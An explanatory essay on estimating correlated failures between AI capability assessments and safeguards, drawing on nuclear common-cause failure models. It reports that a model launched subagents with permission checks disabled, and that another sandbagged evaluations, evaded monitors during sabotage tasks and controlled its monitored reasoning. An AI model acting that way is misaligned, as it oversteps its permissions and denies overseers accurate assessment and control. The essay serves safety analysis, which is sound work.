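# Combining capability and safeguard assessments when their failures may be correlated

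## Two assessments and the assumption that joins them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test each one for dangers before releasing it, usually in two parts. In a capability assessment, the developer or an outside tester uses tests and arguments to work out what harm the model could do or help a person do. In a safeguard assessment, testers estimate how often the measures meant to prevent that harm would fail. A safeguard may be training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a classifier (a separate program that checks an exchange and blocks it if it looks dangerous), a monitor that tracks what the model does, a limit on who gets access, or a human reviewer. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and the decision to release the model depends on it.

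Testers have good reason to assess capabilities and safeguards separately. A model that refuses to answer a question doesn't show whether it knew the answer, so testers want safeguards off when they measure capabilities and on when they test the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's November release, has separate chapters on each. Some companies even separate the two in their products. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two names belong to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

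### One model, tested with its safeguards on and off

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains an example of each assessment. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, received several variants of OpenAI's model that differed only in their safeguards. To assess capability, it asked a variant without biological classifiers hard virology questions. The model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from the score, so the score reflects what the model knows but is little evidence of what an ordinary user could get out of it. Developers usually convert such results into a level. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

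To assess the safeguards, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, and counted how often it refused. An early variant with the classifiers off refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100% with the classifiers still off. The variants with full production safeguards refused 100% throughout.

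That last figure deserves some suspicion because the classifiers were blocking everything by themselves. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score both before and after the repair, with no sign that the refusal training underneath was close to useless on this task. SecureBio cares about the refusal training because users can sometimes get past classifiers with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a safeguard), and because a developer may switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

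Residual risk is harder to illustrate with a number because developers often state it as a verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless judged the residual risk acceptable, concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Anthropic likewise says that it weighs both its models' capabilities and its protective measures when judging catastrophic risk.

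### Putting the two together

There was no doubt that GPT-6 Astra had the capability. With other models there often is doubt, and the developer then has two reasons for reassurance, because harm would occur only if the capability assessment were wrong and the safeguards also failed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model has some dangerous ability despite the test results, and a 5% chance that its safeguards would fail. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.5%, or one in 200.

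Developers make the same argument in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the company's "CB-2" threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 paired a finding of no CB-2 capability with the same expanded safeguards.

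The pattern also appears when the concern is the model itself rather than the person using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit their behaviour. It also claims that, for several forms of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated.

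How much the second reassurance adds depends on whether it still holds when the first turns out to be false.

### Independence and conditional probability

Someone with an early flight sets two alarm clocks, each of which fails on 2 mornings in 100. If the failures are independent, both clocks fail on 4 mornings in 10,000. But suppose both run on mains power, and power cuts cause half of each clock's failures. When one clock fails, the chance that the other fails too is then about a half, so both fail on about 1 morning in 100, which is 25 times as often. Testing each clock separately, for however long, wouldn't reveal this difference, because each clock fails on 2 mornings in 100 in both cases.

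The conditional probability of B given A, which mathematicians write P(B | A), is the probability of B among the occasions on which A happens. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Events A and B are independent if P(B | A) = P(B), meaning that learning A has happened doesn't change the probability of B. Multiplying P(A) by P(B) gives the probability that both happen only if the events are independent.

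Now take a model that complies with 1 harmful request in 100 and a classifier that misses 1 in 100. Multiplication suggests that 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. The requests that beat the refusal training are not a random sample, though. They are likelier to have odd wording, or to arrive in innocent-looking pieces, and those features may trouble a classifier too. If the classifier misses 30 in every 100 of *them*, then 3 requests in 1,000 get through, which is 30 times the first estimate. (These figures are invented as well.)

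Ordinary safeguard tests tend not to estimate P(B | A). OpenAI says that its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra attack the model directly, without the production safeguards, so they measure only one layer and estimate P(A). Estimating P(B | A) requires running the classifier on the requests that jailbroke the model.

OpenAI had already made a conditional claim about an earlier release in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain, and that they will still prevent severe harm if an attacker completes one step. The claim is about how well the later barriers work *given* that an earlier one has failed, so evidence for it has to come from attackers who have already got past a barrier. Stopping a high share of attackers in general is weak support, because most of them fail at the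 first barrier.

The same mistake is easy to make when combining a capability assessment with a safeguard assessment. The earlier calculation used 5%, the overall chance that the safeguards fail. It should have used the chance that they fail against a model that has turned out to be more capable than its developer believed. If that chance is 25%, the residual risk is 2.5%, not 0.5%.

### Ten layers

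In safety engineering, defence in depth means using several protections so that the system stays safe even if some fail. The usual picture is a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each hole is a condition that defeats one protection, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, set out the arithmetic that makes the approach attractive. They compare a single technique that fails one time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail one time in 10, where any one of the ten is enough to prevent harm. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

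If instead each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability stays at 0.1. Nine of the ten layers then add no protection, and the developer would have been safer with the single technique.

Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but very little dependence is enough to make the first figure far too low. If each layer still fails one time in ten, but one occasion in 100 has conditions that defeat all ten together, the joint failure probability (the chance that all ten fail on the same occasion) is about one in 100. That is a hundred million times the independent figure and no better than the single technique. An eleventh layer would help only if it held on those occasions.

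Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with notable variation between them. Their comparison was theoretical and included no measured failure rates, so it gives a reason to distrust the figure of one in ten billion but doesn't help estimate the right one.

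### How protections come to fail together

Failures can depend on one another in three ways, and it matters which is at work because the remedies differ.

An outside cause can disable two protections at once, as the power cut does to the clocks. If one configuration setting controls two classifiers, getting it wrong disables both. A lapse can affect many conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons were not running on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026, so they could catch nothing there, however well they had done in tests. Reliability engineers call the loss of several protections to one shared cause a common-cause failure, and a standard measure of it is the beta factor. The natural remedy is to remove what the protections share, for example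 by giving each classifier its own setting.

One failure can also cause another. A faulty classifier could flag thousands of harmless conversations and overwhelm the human reviewers behind it, so that they let a dangerous one through. A small cascade occurred in Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that, in very rare cases, the model launched subagents, helper agents that it starts and directs, with permission checks disabled. By overstepping in this way, the model removed a protection from whatever its subagents did next. These cases and some other workarounds together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and they served to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an aim of the model's own.

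A more ordinary cascade, which requires no deception, runs from the capability assessment to the safeguards. Developers choose safeguards to suit the capability they have found; OpenAI describes those on GPT-5.6 as adapted to each model's capability profile. If the assessment comes out too low, the safeguards will probably be too weak. One of the doubts that Mowshowitz (2026) raises about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* therefore applies to the safeguards too. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but is not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it arrived. If the tests missed such a jump, the developer would be relying on safeguards chosen for a weaker model.

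Some causes of failure can act on the protection meant to guard against them, unlike a power cut, which doesn't target the second clock. A person trying to jailbreak a model can keep trying until something works, so the average harmful request is a poor guide to the one that eventually gets through. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests, which makes sense only if attackers search too.

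The model itself may also try to defeat a safeguard, and a single ability could then undermine both assessments. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed on evaluations without detection, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks that the company had set it. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. That control is an obvious candidate for a common cause of both results. If a developer underrated such a model because it had sandbagged, the developer would be relying on monitors that the model could also evade.

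These tests measured what the model can do when instructed, so they are not evidence that it does so unprompted. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. But a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of a model's inclinations when the model is better at evading monitors. Anthropic found no sandbagging and no long-horizon evasion of oversight when it monitored Mythos 5.1. It also found the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling its reasoning text and at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

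A developer therefore has to estimate the probability of joint failure, in which the capability assessment is wrong and the safeguards fail on the same occasion, or several safeguards fail together. Separate tests do not settle this. Two developers could get the same results from the same tests and still put the residual risk at 0.5% and 2.5%, because they disagree about a conditional probability that neither has measured. They might then reasonably differ on whether to release the model, so a developer also has to decide how its estimate should affect the safeguards it adds, the evidence it asks for first, and whether it releases the model.

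## How reliability engineers model failures with a common cause

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate conditional probabilities of this kind since the 1970s. A reactor depends on equipment that rarely runs, such as diesel generators for when the grid connection fails, and plants install duplicates so that one breakdown does no harm. Serious accidents are too rare for engineers to count how often all the duplicates fail when needed. They therefore use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they map the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each.

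### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of outside power, and moves forward in time. At each safety system it splits into one branch where the system works and another where it fails. Every path ends in an outcome, and the analyst finds the probability of that path by multiplying the probabilities along it. The probabilities at each split come from fault trees. The analyst puts a failure, such as "no emergency power", at the top of a fault tree and works backwards to the smaller failures that would cause it. An OR gate joins failures that are each enough to cause the one above, and an AND gate joins failures that must happen together to cause it.

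In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two generators, either of which can carry the load. Emergency power fails only if both generators fail, so a fault tree joins the two failures at an AND gate. If each generator fails 1 time in 100 and the tree contains nothing else, the calculated chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and the plant would lose all power once in 200,000 years. This calculation omits any single cause that could disable both generators, such as a mechanic fitting the same wrong part to each.

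The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used the term "common-mode failure" for any set of failures with a single cause, in the broadest sense of cause. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (NUREG-2225, 2018), a 1983 guide distinguished events such as fires that damage several things at once, systems that rely on other systems, and components that share a design, a manufacturer or a maintenance routine. Only the dependence between components came to be called common-cause failure. An analyst can include a fire or a shared electricity supply in a fault tree, but nobody can list every way in which a maintenance routine might go wrong. Analysts needed a separate numerical estimate for those unlisted causes, because experience showed that they contributed heavily to the loss of safety systems.

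### From coupling factors to a number

The NRC's 1998 guidelines on common-cause modelling, NUREG/CR-5485, set out how to arrive at that number. The analyst starts by looking for groups of components that one cause could reach. The components in a group must share a coupling factor, a feature through which the cause reaches them all. For example, a badly written maintenance instruction can become a common cause of failure if it covers both generators. The NRC says to look for coupling factors in hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment.

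The analyst next screens the groups, since a plant has far more than anyone can study closely. Some can be dropped on inspection because their members share too little. For each of the others, the analyst can put in a deliberately high common-cause probability and solve the tree again. If the plant's total risk barely changes, the group isn't worth studying further.

For each remaining group, the analyst adds entries to the fault tree. If the group is a pair, the analyst adds "A and B fail from a shared cause" to the existing entries "A fails" and "B fails", and connects it through an OR gate so that this event alone is enough for the pair to fail. A group of three components needs four such entries, one for each pair and one for all three. The analyst then chooses a model that expresses the probabilities of these entries with a few parameters, estimates the parameters from past failures,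 and solves the whole tree.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest such model divides a component's failures in two. Let Q be the total probability that a component fails when needed, and let the beta factor, β, be the share of those failures that come from a cause which also takes out the duplicates. A component then fails by itself with probability (1 − β)Q, and a shared cause strikes with probability βQ. Two channels (parallel means of doing the same job, like the two generators) are both lost if the shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail by itself on the same occasion:

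P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The sum counts twice the occasions on which both of these things happen, but for small Q the error is negligible.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and separate failures that coincide contribute 0.009², or 0.000081. The probability that both channels fail is therefore 0.001081, about 11 times the 0.0001 calculated under independence. In the invented plant, a total loss of power comes once in about 18,500 years instead of once in 200,000.

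Adding a third channel barely lowers the probability of total failure. The probability that all three fail separately is 0.009³, which is less than one in a million, but the shared cause contributes βQ = 0.001, so the total is about 0.001001. If the channels failed independently, the total would be one in a million, about a thousand times lower. Adding more channels cannot bring the total below βQ.

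Making the two channels less alike would help the plant more than adding a third. If, for example, buying the second generator from a different manufacturer halved β to 0.05, the joint failure probability would fall to about 0.00059, a 45% reduction, compared with 7% from the third channel.

Dividing the formula by Q gives the probability that the second channel fails given that the first has failed:

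P(second fails | first fails) ≈ β + (1 − β)²Q

This equals 0.1081 in the example. For reliable equipment the second term is tiny, so β is roughly the conditional probability P(B | A), which separate tests do not measure.

The formula also shows that dependence matters more as components get better. If each channel fails only once in 1,000 times and β stays at 0.1, both fail with probability 0.000101. That is about 100 times the probability if failures were independent, compared with 11 times for the less reliable channels. Making every component ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, whereas the gain would be a hundredfold if failures were independent.

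### Groups of three or more

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. This assumption is harmless with two components but often too pessimistic with three or four, since a bad batch of parts may have gone into two pumps but not the third.

The multiple Greek letter model allows for partial failures by adding a letter for each further component. Beta is now the probability that a component's failure has a cause that also takes out at least one other member. Gamma, γ, is the probability that such a cause takes out at least two others, and a group of four needs a delta as well. For three components, the shared-cause entries in the tree have these probabilities:

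all three fail: βγQ

one particular pair fails: ½β(1 − γ)Q

The factor of one half appears because each component belongs to two pairs. With Q and β as before and an invented γ of 0.3, the probability that all three channels fail is about 0.00031, which is less than a third of the beta-factor result but about 300 times the result under independence. Setting γ to 1 recovers the beta-factor model.

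Greek letters are awkward to estimate, because they describe what happens to a given component, while a plant's records list events. Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987, and it works from the events directly. The factor αₖ is the fraction of all failure events in a group that involve exactly k components. If the records for pairs of pumps contain 100 events, of which 98 disabled one pump and two disabled both, then α₁ is 0.98 and α₂ is 0.02. For duplicates that a plant tests in turn, the NRC gives the joint failure probability of a pair as

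P(both fail) = (α₁Q)² + α₂Q

which is the beta-factor formula with α₂ in the place of β. Testing the duplicates together changes the conversion but not the idea. The NRC uses alpha factors for all its common-cause calculations, partly because they match the way it collects data.

These models usually assume symmetry, meaning that the probability of a shared failure depends on how many components it disables and not on which ones. This is reasonable for three pumps of the same make in the same building.

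### What to draw and what to leave to a parameter

A common-cause parameter covers causes that the fault tree doesn't show, so an analyst who adds a cause to the tree needs the parameter less. The NRC gives the example of relief valves that all draw on one power supply. If the tree omits the supply, the common-cause entry for the valves can roughly account for it. But when the analyst is estimating how much risk a faulty supply created, the NRC wants the tree to show the supply explicitly, as a single failure that disables every valve. The analyst can then estimate the probability of that failure at the plant in question, whereas the parameter averages over the various failures at many plants.

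Engineers disagree about which failures to count as common-cause events. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), who work for the electric power industry's research institute, EPRI, and the reactor company Westinghouse, object to including failures from extreme environmental stress among the ordinary common-cause events. For example, debris that washes into a plant's water intake may disable several components at once, but it does so because of the same event that has just disturbed the plant. The usual method spreads such failures at random over every kind of accident, whereas they would model them as consequences of the event. Their argument seems right, because an average over all accidents will tend to overstate the danger in calm weather and understate it in a storm.

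*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems with digital control systems. If one digital controller fails and takes down pumps and valves in several systems, the analyst should model that connection explicitly. Redundant copies of the same software failing together is an ordinary common-cause failure, and the model needs a parameter for it. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether that parameter could be estimated from operating records.

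The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. If two classifiers share a configuration setting, a developer can model that setting as a single point of failure and estimate how often people get it wrong. If the classifiers learned from overlapping training data, there may be no particular fault to model, and the developer needs a number for their tendency to miss the same things.

### Where the parameters come from

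The alpha factors for American reactors come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. According to the NRC's manual for the database, the laboratory's staff search the event reports that plants send to the regulator and two equipment-failure reporting systems for failures that belong to common-cause events. They then code each event with its cause, its coupling factor and the components it affected.

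Coding events requires judgement because many are only partly common-cause failures. One pump may have stopped while its twin was running badly, or the twin may have failed a week later. Coders handle this with weights. If they think the damaged twin had a 10% chance of failing when needed, they count the event as 0.9 of a single failure and 0.1 of a double one. A second weight of 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0 reflects how close together the failures were, relative to how long the equipment must run in an accident (often 24 hours). Analysts must also adjust for differences in group size, for instance when they use an event among four pumps to estimate a parameter for a group of two.

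Even with weights, there are too few events to estimate every type of component reliably from its own records. The laboratory starts from a prior, an initial estimate based on pooled records, and adjusts it towards the records for each type. The fewer records a type has, the more the prior determines its estimate.

For pairs of components, Wishart and colleagues give a prior for α₂ of 0.0205 across all causes, about a fifth of the 0.1 in the worked example. Ma and colleagues give 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. Even this small factor makes joint failure much more likely. If, for illustration, a pump fails to start once in 1,000 times, two pumps fail together about 12 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

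The values differ considerably between types of equipment. Idaho National Laboratory recently estimated separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers and generators. The priors for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the general prior. The prior for strainers, which filter debris out of the water, is two to three times higher than the general one, which is to be expected because dirty water reaches every strainer in an intake. Ma and colleagues report agreement that the new estimates should replace the general ones, and the laboratory planned to use them in its 2026 update, which draws on records from 2011 to 2025.

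Recorded common-cause events are becoming rarer. The database has 164 for 1997–2001, 44 for 2012–2016 and 13 for the four years 2017–2020. Only two of those 13 disabled every component in the group. The decline is good for safety but makes the parameters harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues think a new method may become necessary.

It is also unclear what counts as a failure. Wishart and colleagues found that 53 of the 164 common-cause events recorded from 2006 to 2020, almost a third, were "setpoint" events, in which the level that triggers a device had drifted out of tolerance. They suspect that many of these devices would still have done their job. If so, those events were breaches of a specification and should not be in a database of failures.

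### Reassessment after a failure

The parameters so far describe a plant in which nothing has gone wrong. NUREG-2225 covers how the estimate changes after an inspector finds one component broken. The NRC uses the method to grade how serious a plant's lapse was by calculating how much the lapse raised the risk of an accident.

Leaving the duplicate at its old failure probability would be a mistake, because the first failure is evidence that some cause is at work which may reach the duplicate too. For a pair, the NRC replaces the old value Q with

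P(B fails | A has failed) = α₁Q + α₂

For the pumps above, learning that the first has failed raises the probability that the second fails from 0.1% to about 1.2%. That is 12 times higher, though the second pump is still likely to work.

In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel generator failed to start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Workers had painted the generator just after its last successful test, but nobody had recently painted the other generator in the group. On a narrow view, the failure was independent because the second generator did not have the same problem.

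The NRC rejected that view because it attributed the problem to the plant's failure to check that equipment still worked after maintenance, and the requirement to check applied to both generators. With a different schedule, workers might have painted both generators or made some other mistake on the second one, and nobody would have noticed until the plant needed power. In another case, a generator leaked oil because a plastic shipping plug had been left for a year where a metal cap belonged. The other four generators had metal caps, but the purchasing process that had failed to order the right cap supplied parts for all five.

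A shared cause can produce different faults. If poor procedures led someone to set a switch wrongly on one valve, checking the same switch on the next valve doesn't show that the valve is sound, because the same procedures may have led someone to install its packing badly. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a classifier switched off after a careless update needs to confirm that the other classifiers are switched on, but the same update process may have given one of them the wrong threshold.

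Plant owners have often responded to an NRC finding by testing the duplicates and showing that they work. The NRC gives no credit for these tests. Even the raised probability of failure is low, so the NRC expects the duplicates to pass. It also assumes that whatever worked during an event could have failed. If it credited every success, it would assign zero risk to any lapse that didn't cause an accident.

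That rule is suited to estimating how much risk the plant ran. It would be a poor way to judge whether the second generator works now, because a successful test is evidence that it does. A developer that discovers a failed safeguard needs to answer both questions. It should test the remaining safeguards before relying on them, but good results shouldn't persuade it that the risk it had already run was small.

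The NRC acknowledges two weaknesses in its method. An average α₂ may be too high or too low for the particular lapse. The method also applies only within a group, so a bad maintenance process that raises the risk for the generators leaves the estimate for the pumps unchanged, although it may well affect them too. However, the NRC believes that leaving the old probabilities in place would always understate the risk. In a separate report on how to define groups and how to treat equipment at neighbouring reactors, the NRC accepts that modelling uncertainties can also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

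### Assigning a cause to each failure

Plant owners objected to the use of an average. They argued that if damp disabled a generator, the reassessment shouldn't use a parameter that includes design flaws and human error. Ma and colleagues describe the causal alpha-factor model, developed in response, which calculates a separate factor for each of five groups of causes. The table gives values of α₂ for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start.

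| Cause of the failure | α₂ |
|---|---|
| All causes together | 0.0107 |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 0.0152 |
| Human action or procedure | 0.0194 |
| Environment | 0.0347 |

The figures for the three separate causes are all higher than the figure for all causes together because the overall figure is an average, and the two remaining groups (faults internal to a component, such as wear, and a miscellaneous category) bring it down. Worn parts tend to fail one at a time. Extreme environmental stress is at the high end of the range, and Wishart and colleagues report an α₂ of 0.219 for it across all types of component, about ten times the general prior.

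The cause of a failure therefore affects how far it is likely to spread, and a causal factor would be the better basis for reassessment if the records supported it. Wishart and colleagues doubt that they do, because the database allows only one cause per event, while real failures have chains of causes. In their example from the coding manual, maintenance staff left a pump's control cabinet badly sealed, a steam leak filled the room, and the humidity made the pump fail. A coder could reasonably record the cause as either environment or human error.

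The coders' choices vary. For one common-cause event, the database lists the cause as an installation error in the record of the event but as an inadequate procedure in the records of the two component failures that made it up. The "unknown" category holds two common-cause events and 437.6 independent ones (the decimal comes from weighting). Wishart and colleagues think this imbalance probably reflects the coding, since investigators may spend more effort explaining a double failure than a single one.

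Splitting sparse data by cause also makes the estimates very uncertain. About a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle. For one entry in 20, the error factor exceeds 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would discard every entry above 20 and ask experts for a judgement where a number is still needed. Ma and colleagues also prefer, for now, estimates split by component type to estimates split by cause.

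### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

The symmetry assumption is one of the first to fail here, because refusal training, a classifier and a human reviewer differ in kind and no single β describes them. Knowing that a request got past the refusal training may be much more useful for predicting whether the classifier will miss it than knowing that it got past the reviewer.

A capability assessment is even harder to treat as a component. Engineers can count how often a pump fails to start because each attempt is a separate trial. A wrong conclusion about what a model can do stays wrong for every request until someone corrects it, so the requests are not separate trials of the assessment.

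The nuclear estimates also depend on failure rates changing slowly. A 15-year window of records makes sense if a pump in 2025 is much like a pump in 2011. AI models change faster. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 in November. Attackers' methods also change, and a newly published jailbreak can raise a safeguard's failure rate overnight even if the safeguard stays the same.

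AI developers have no records comparable to the decades of coded failure reports behind the nuclear parameters, and borrowing the nuclear values would be a mistake. Those values are low partly because machines wear out at different times, whereas software doesn't wear out. Two copies of a classifier with the same settings will generally miss the same input, so β is close to 1 for failures of that kind. Two classifiers with different designs should do better, but a β of 0.01 or 0.02 taken from pumps wouldn't show how much better. A single β also doesn't account for some requests being hard for almost any checker, which shared-difficulty models describe directly.

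A developer can send a very large number of harmful requests through all its safeguards, whereas a plant operator can't start its generators a million times to see how often both fail. The developer can therefore measure the conditional probability for those requests without a borrowed parameter. But it can't use repeated trials to measure the chance that its capability assessment is wrong *and* its safeguards are too weak for the model it actually has, because each model gives it only one case.

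## The probability of capability and safeguards failing together

Suppose a developer has tested a model and concluded that it lacks some dangerous capability. Let A be the event that the model has the capability despite this conclusion, and let F be the event that the safeguards fail against a serious attempt to misuse the model. If F happens without A, the attacker gets past the safeguards but the model can't help. Harm requires both, so the developer needs to know P(A and F).

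### The covariance and its limits

Let a be 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't, and define f in the same way for F. The expected value of a (its average, weighted by probability) is P(A), and that of f is P(F). The product af is 1 only if both events happen, so its expected value is P(A and F). Statisticians define the covariance of two quantities as the expected value of their product minus the product of their expected values. Here that means Cov(A, F) = P(A and F) − P(A) × P(F), or

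P(A and F) = P(A) × P(F) + Cov(A, F).

This holds whatever connects the two events. The covariance is simply the error that a developer makes by multiplying. Another way to write it is

Cov(A, F) = P(A) × [1 − P(A)] × [P(F | A) − P(F | not A)],

so it is positive if the safeguards are likelier to fail on a model that has the capability than on one that lacks it.

P(A) and P(F) limit the covariance but don't determine it. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so P(A and F) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(F). It is at least P(A) + P(F) − 1, because two events whose probabilities total more than 1 have to overlap. If that figure is negative, the lower limit is zero.

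The table uses the same invented figures, P(A) = 0.10 and P(F) = 0.05, and shows four possible values of P(A and F), including both limits.

| P(F given A) | P(F given not A) | P(A and F) | Multiple of the independent figure | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.03 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.69 |

Every row is consistent with the same two separate assessments. In the third row, the safeguards would fail 30% of the time on a model that turned out to have the capability, so the joint probability is six times the product of the two separate probabilities.

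The phi coefficient is the covariance divided by the square root of P(A)[1 − P(A)]P(F)[1 − P(F)], which turns it into a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that phi can't reach 1 unless the two probabilities are equal, so the same value can mean different things for different pairs of probabilities. In this example, a phi of 0.38 is more than half of the highest possible value.

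Safeguards are still useful when the failures are dependent. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second protection reduces risk whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. In the third row, the safeguards cut the risk from 0.10 to 0.03, and even at the upper limit they halve it.

### Doubt about a model and failures in use

A developer can estimate P(F) from repeated trials, whereas P(A) measures how much the developer should doubt its conclusion about a single model. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) draw this distinction for safety-critical software in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* and show why testing may not remove that doubt.

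In one example, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. An engineer can then be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests resemble real use. If the engineer is only 99% sure that they do, and assumes the claim is false if they don't, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind would reduce the doubt due to chance, but not the doubt about whether the tests are realistic.

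The equivalent assumption in a capability assessment is that the testers saw the best the model could do. If the model was sandbagging, they may learn very little from another thousand questions of the same kind.

Doubts about separate arguments can also be dependent. Bloomfield and Littlewood explain that two arguments, each giving 90% confidence in the same claim, together give 99% only if they are independent. With the strongest positive dependence, confidence stays at 90%.

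The effect of correlation depends on whether either argument is enough or both have to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about misuse for cyberattacks, in which several claims all have to be true. It treats the claims as independent. If two claims each have a 90% probability of being true, independence gives an 81% probability that both are, and positive dependence would raise that towards 90%. Assuming independence is therefore cautious when every claim has to hold, but it overstates safety when a developer relies on one protection to make up for the failure of another.

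### Why the beta factor fits badly

The beta-factor model would fit the example above if a common cause had a probability of about 0.028. The same is true of the similar formula for safety barriers in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026).

A wrong conclusion about a model's capabilities and a flaw in a classifier are connected because a more capable model may be harder to safeguard. Otherwise, it is hard to see a common cause, since the two failures are unlike each other and no outside event, such as a power cut, would produce both.

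A single β can't describe these numbers either. For duplicates, the conditional probability that β approximates is the same in both directions. Here P(F | A) is 0.30, but P(A | F) is 0.03 ÷ 0.05, or 0.60. A developer that used either figure as β would get the other conditional probability wrong.

Training a more capable model may make the classifier fail more often, but improving the classifier doesn't change how capable the model is. Still, learning about either one provides evidence about the other. In the example, learning that the safeguards have failed should raise the developer's probability for the hidden capability from 10% to 60%, so a safeguard failure is a reason to recheck the capability assessment.

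### True capability as a hidden variable

A better model includes the thing that connects the two events, which is the model's true capability. The developer can't observe it directly. It affects both the result of the assessment and the chance that the safeguards hold:

```
                    True capability
                     /           \
                    v             v
       Assessment result       Safeguards hold or fail
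```

This is a small Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable comes with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The lack of an arrow between the two lower boxes means that, for someone who knew the true capability exactly, the assessment result would be no further help in predicting whether the safeguards fail. (Developers choose safeguards to suit the assessment, which would justify another arrow. The example below avoids the complication by considering only models that the assessment cleared, all of which get the same safeguards.)

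Suppose there are three kinds of model. Some are harmless, some have the dangerous capability, and some have it and are also good at evading tests and monitors. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of model | Probability before the assessment | Chance of being cleared | Probability once cleared | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 75% | 90% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Dangerous | 20% | 15% | 4% | 15% |
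| Dangerous and evasive | 5% | 90% | 6% | 40% |

The assessment clears 75% of all models, and 10% of those are dangerous, so P(A) = 0.10. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives P(F) = 0.05. For the two dangerous kinds alone, the sum is 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.03, the same joint probability as before.

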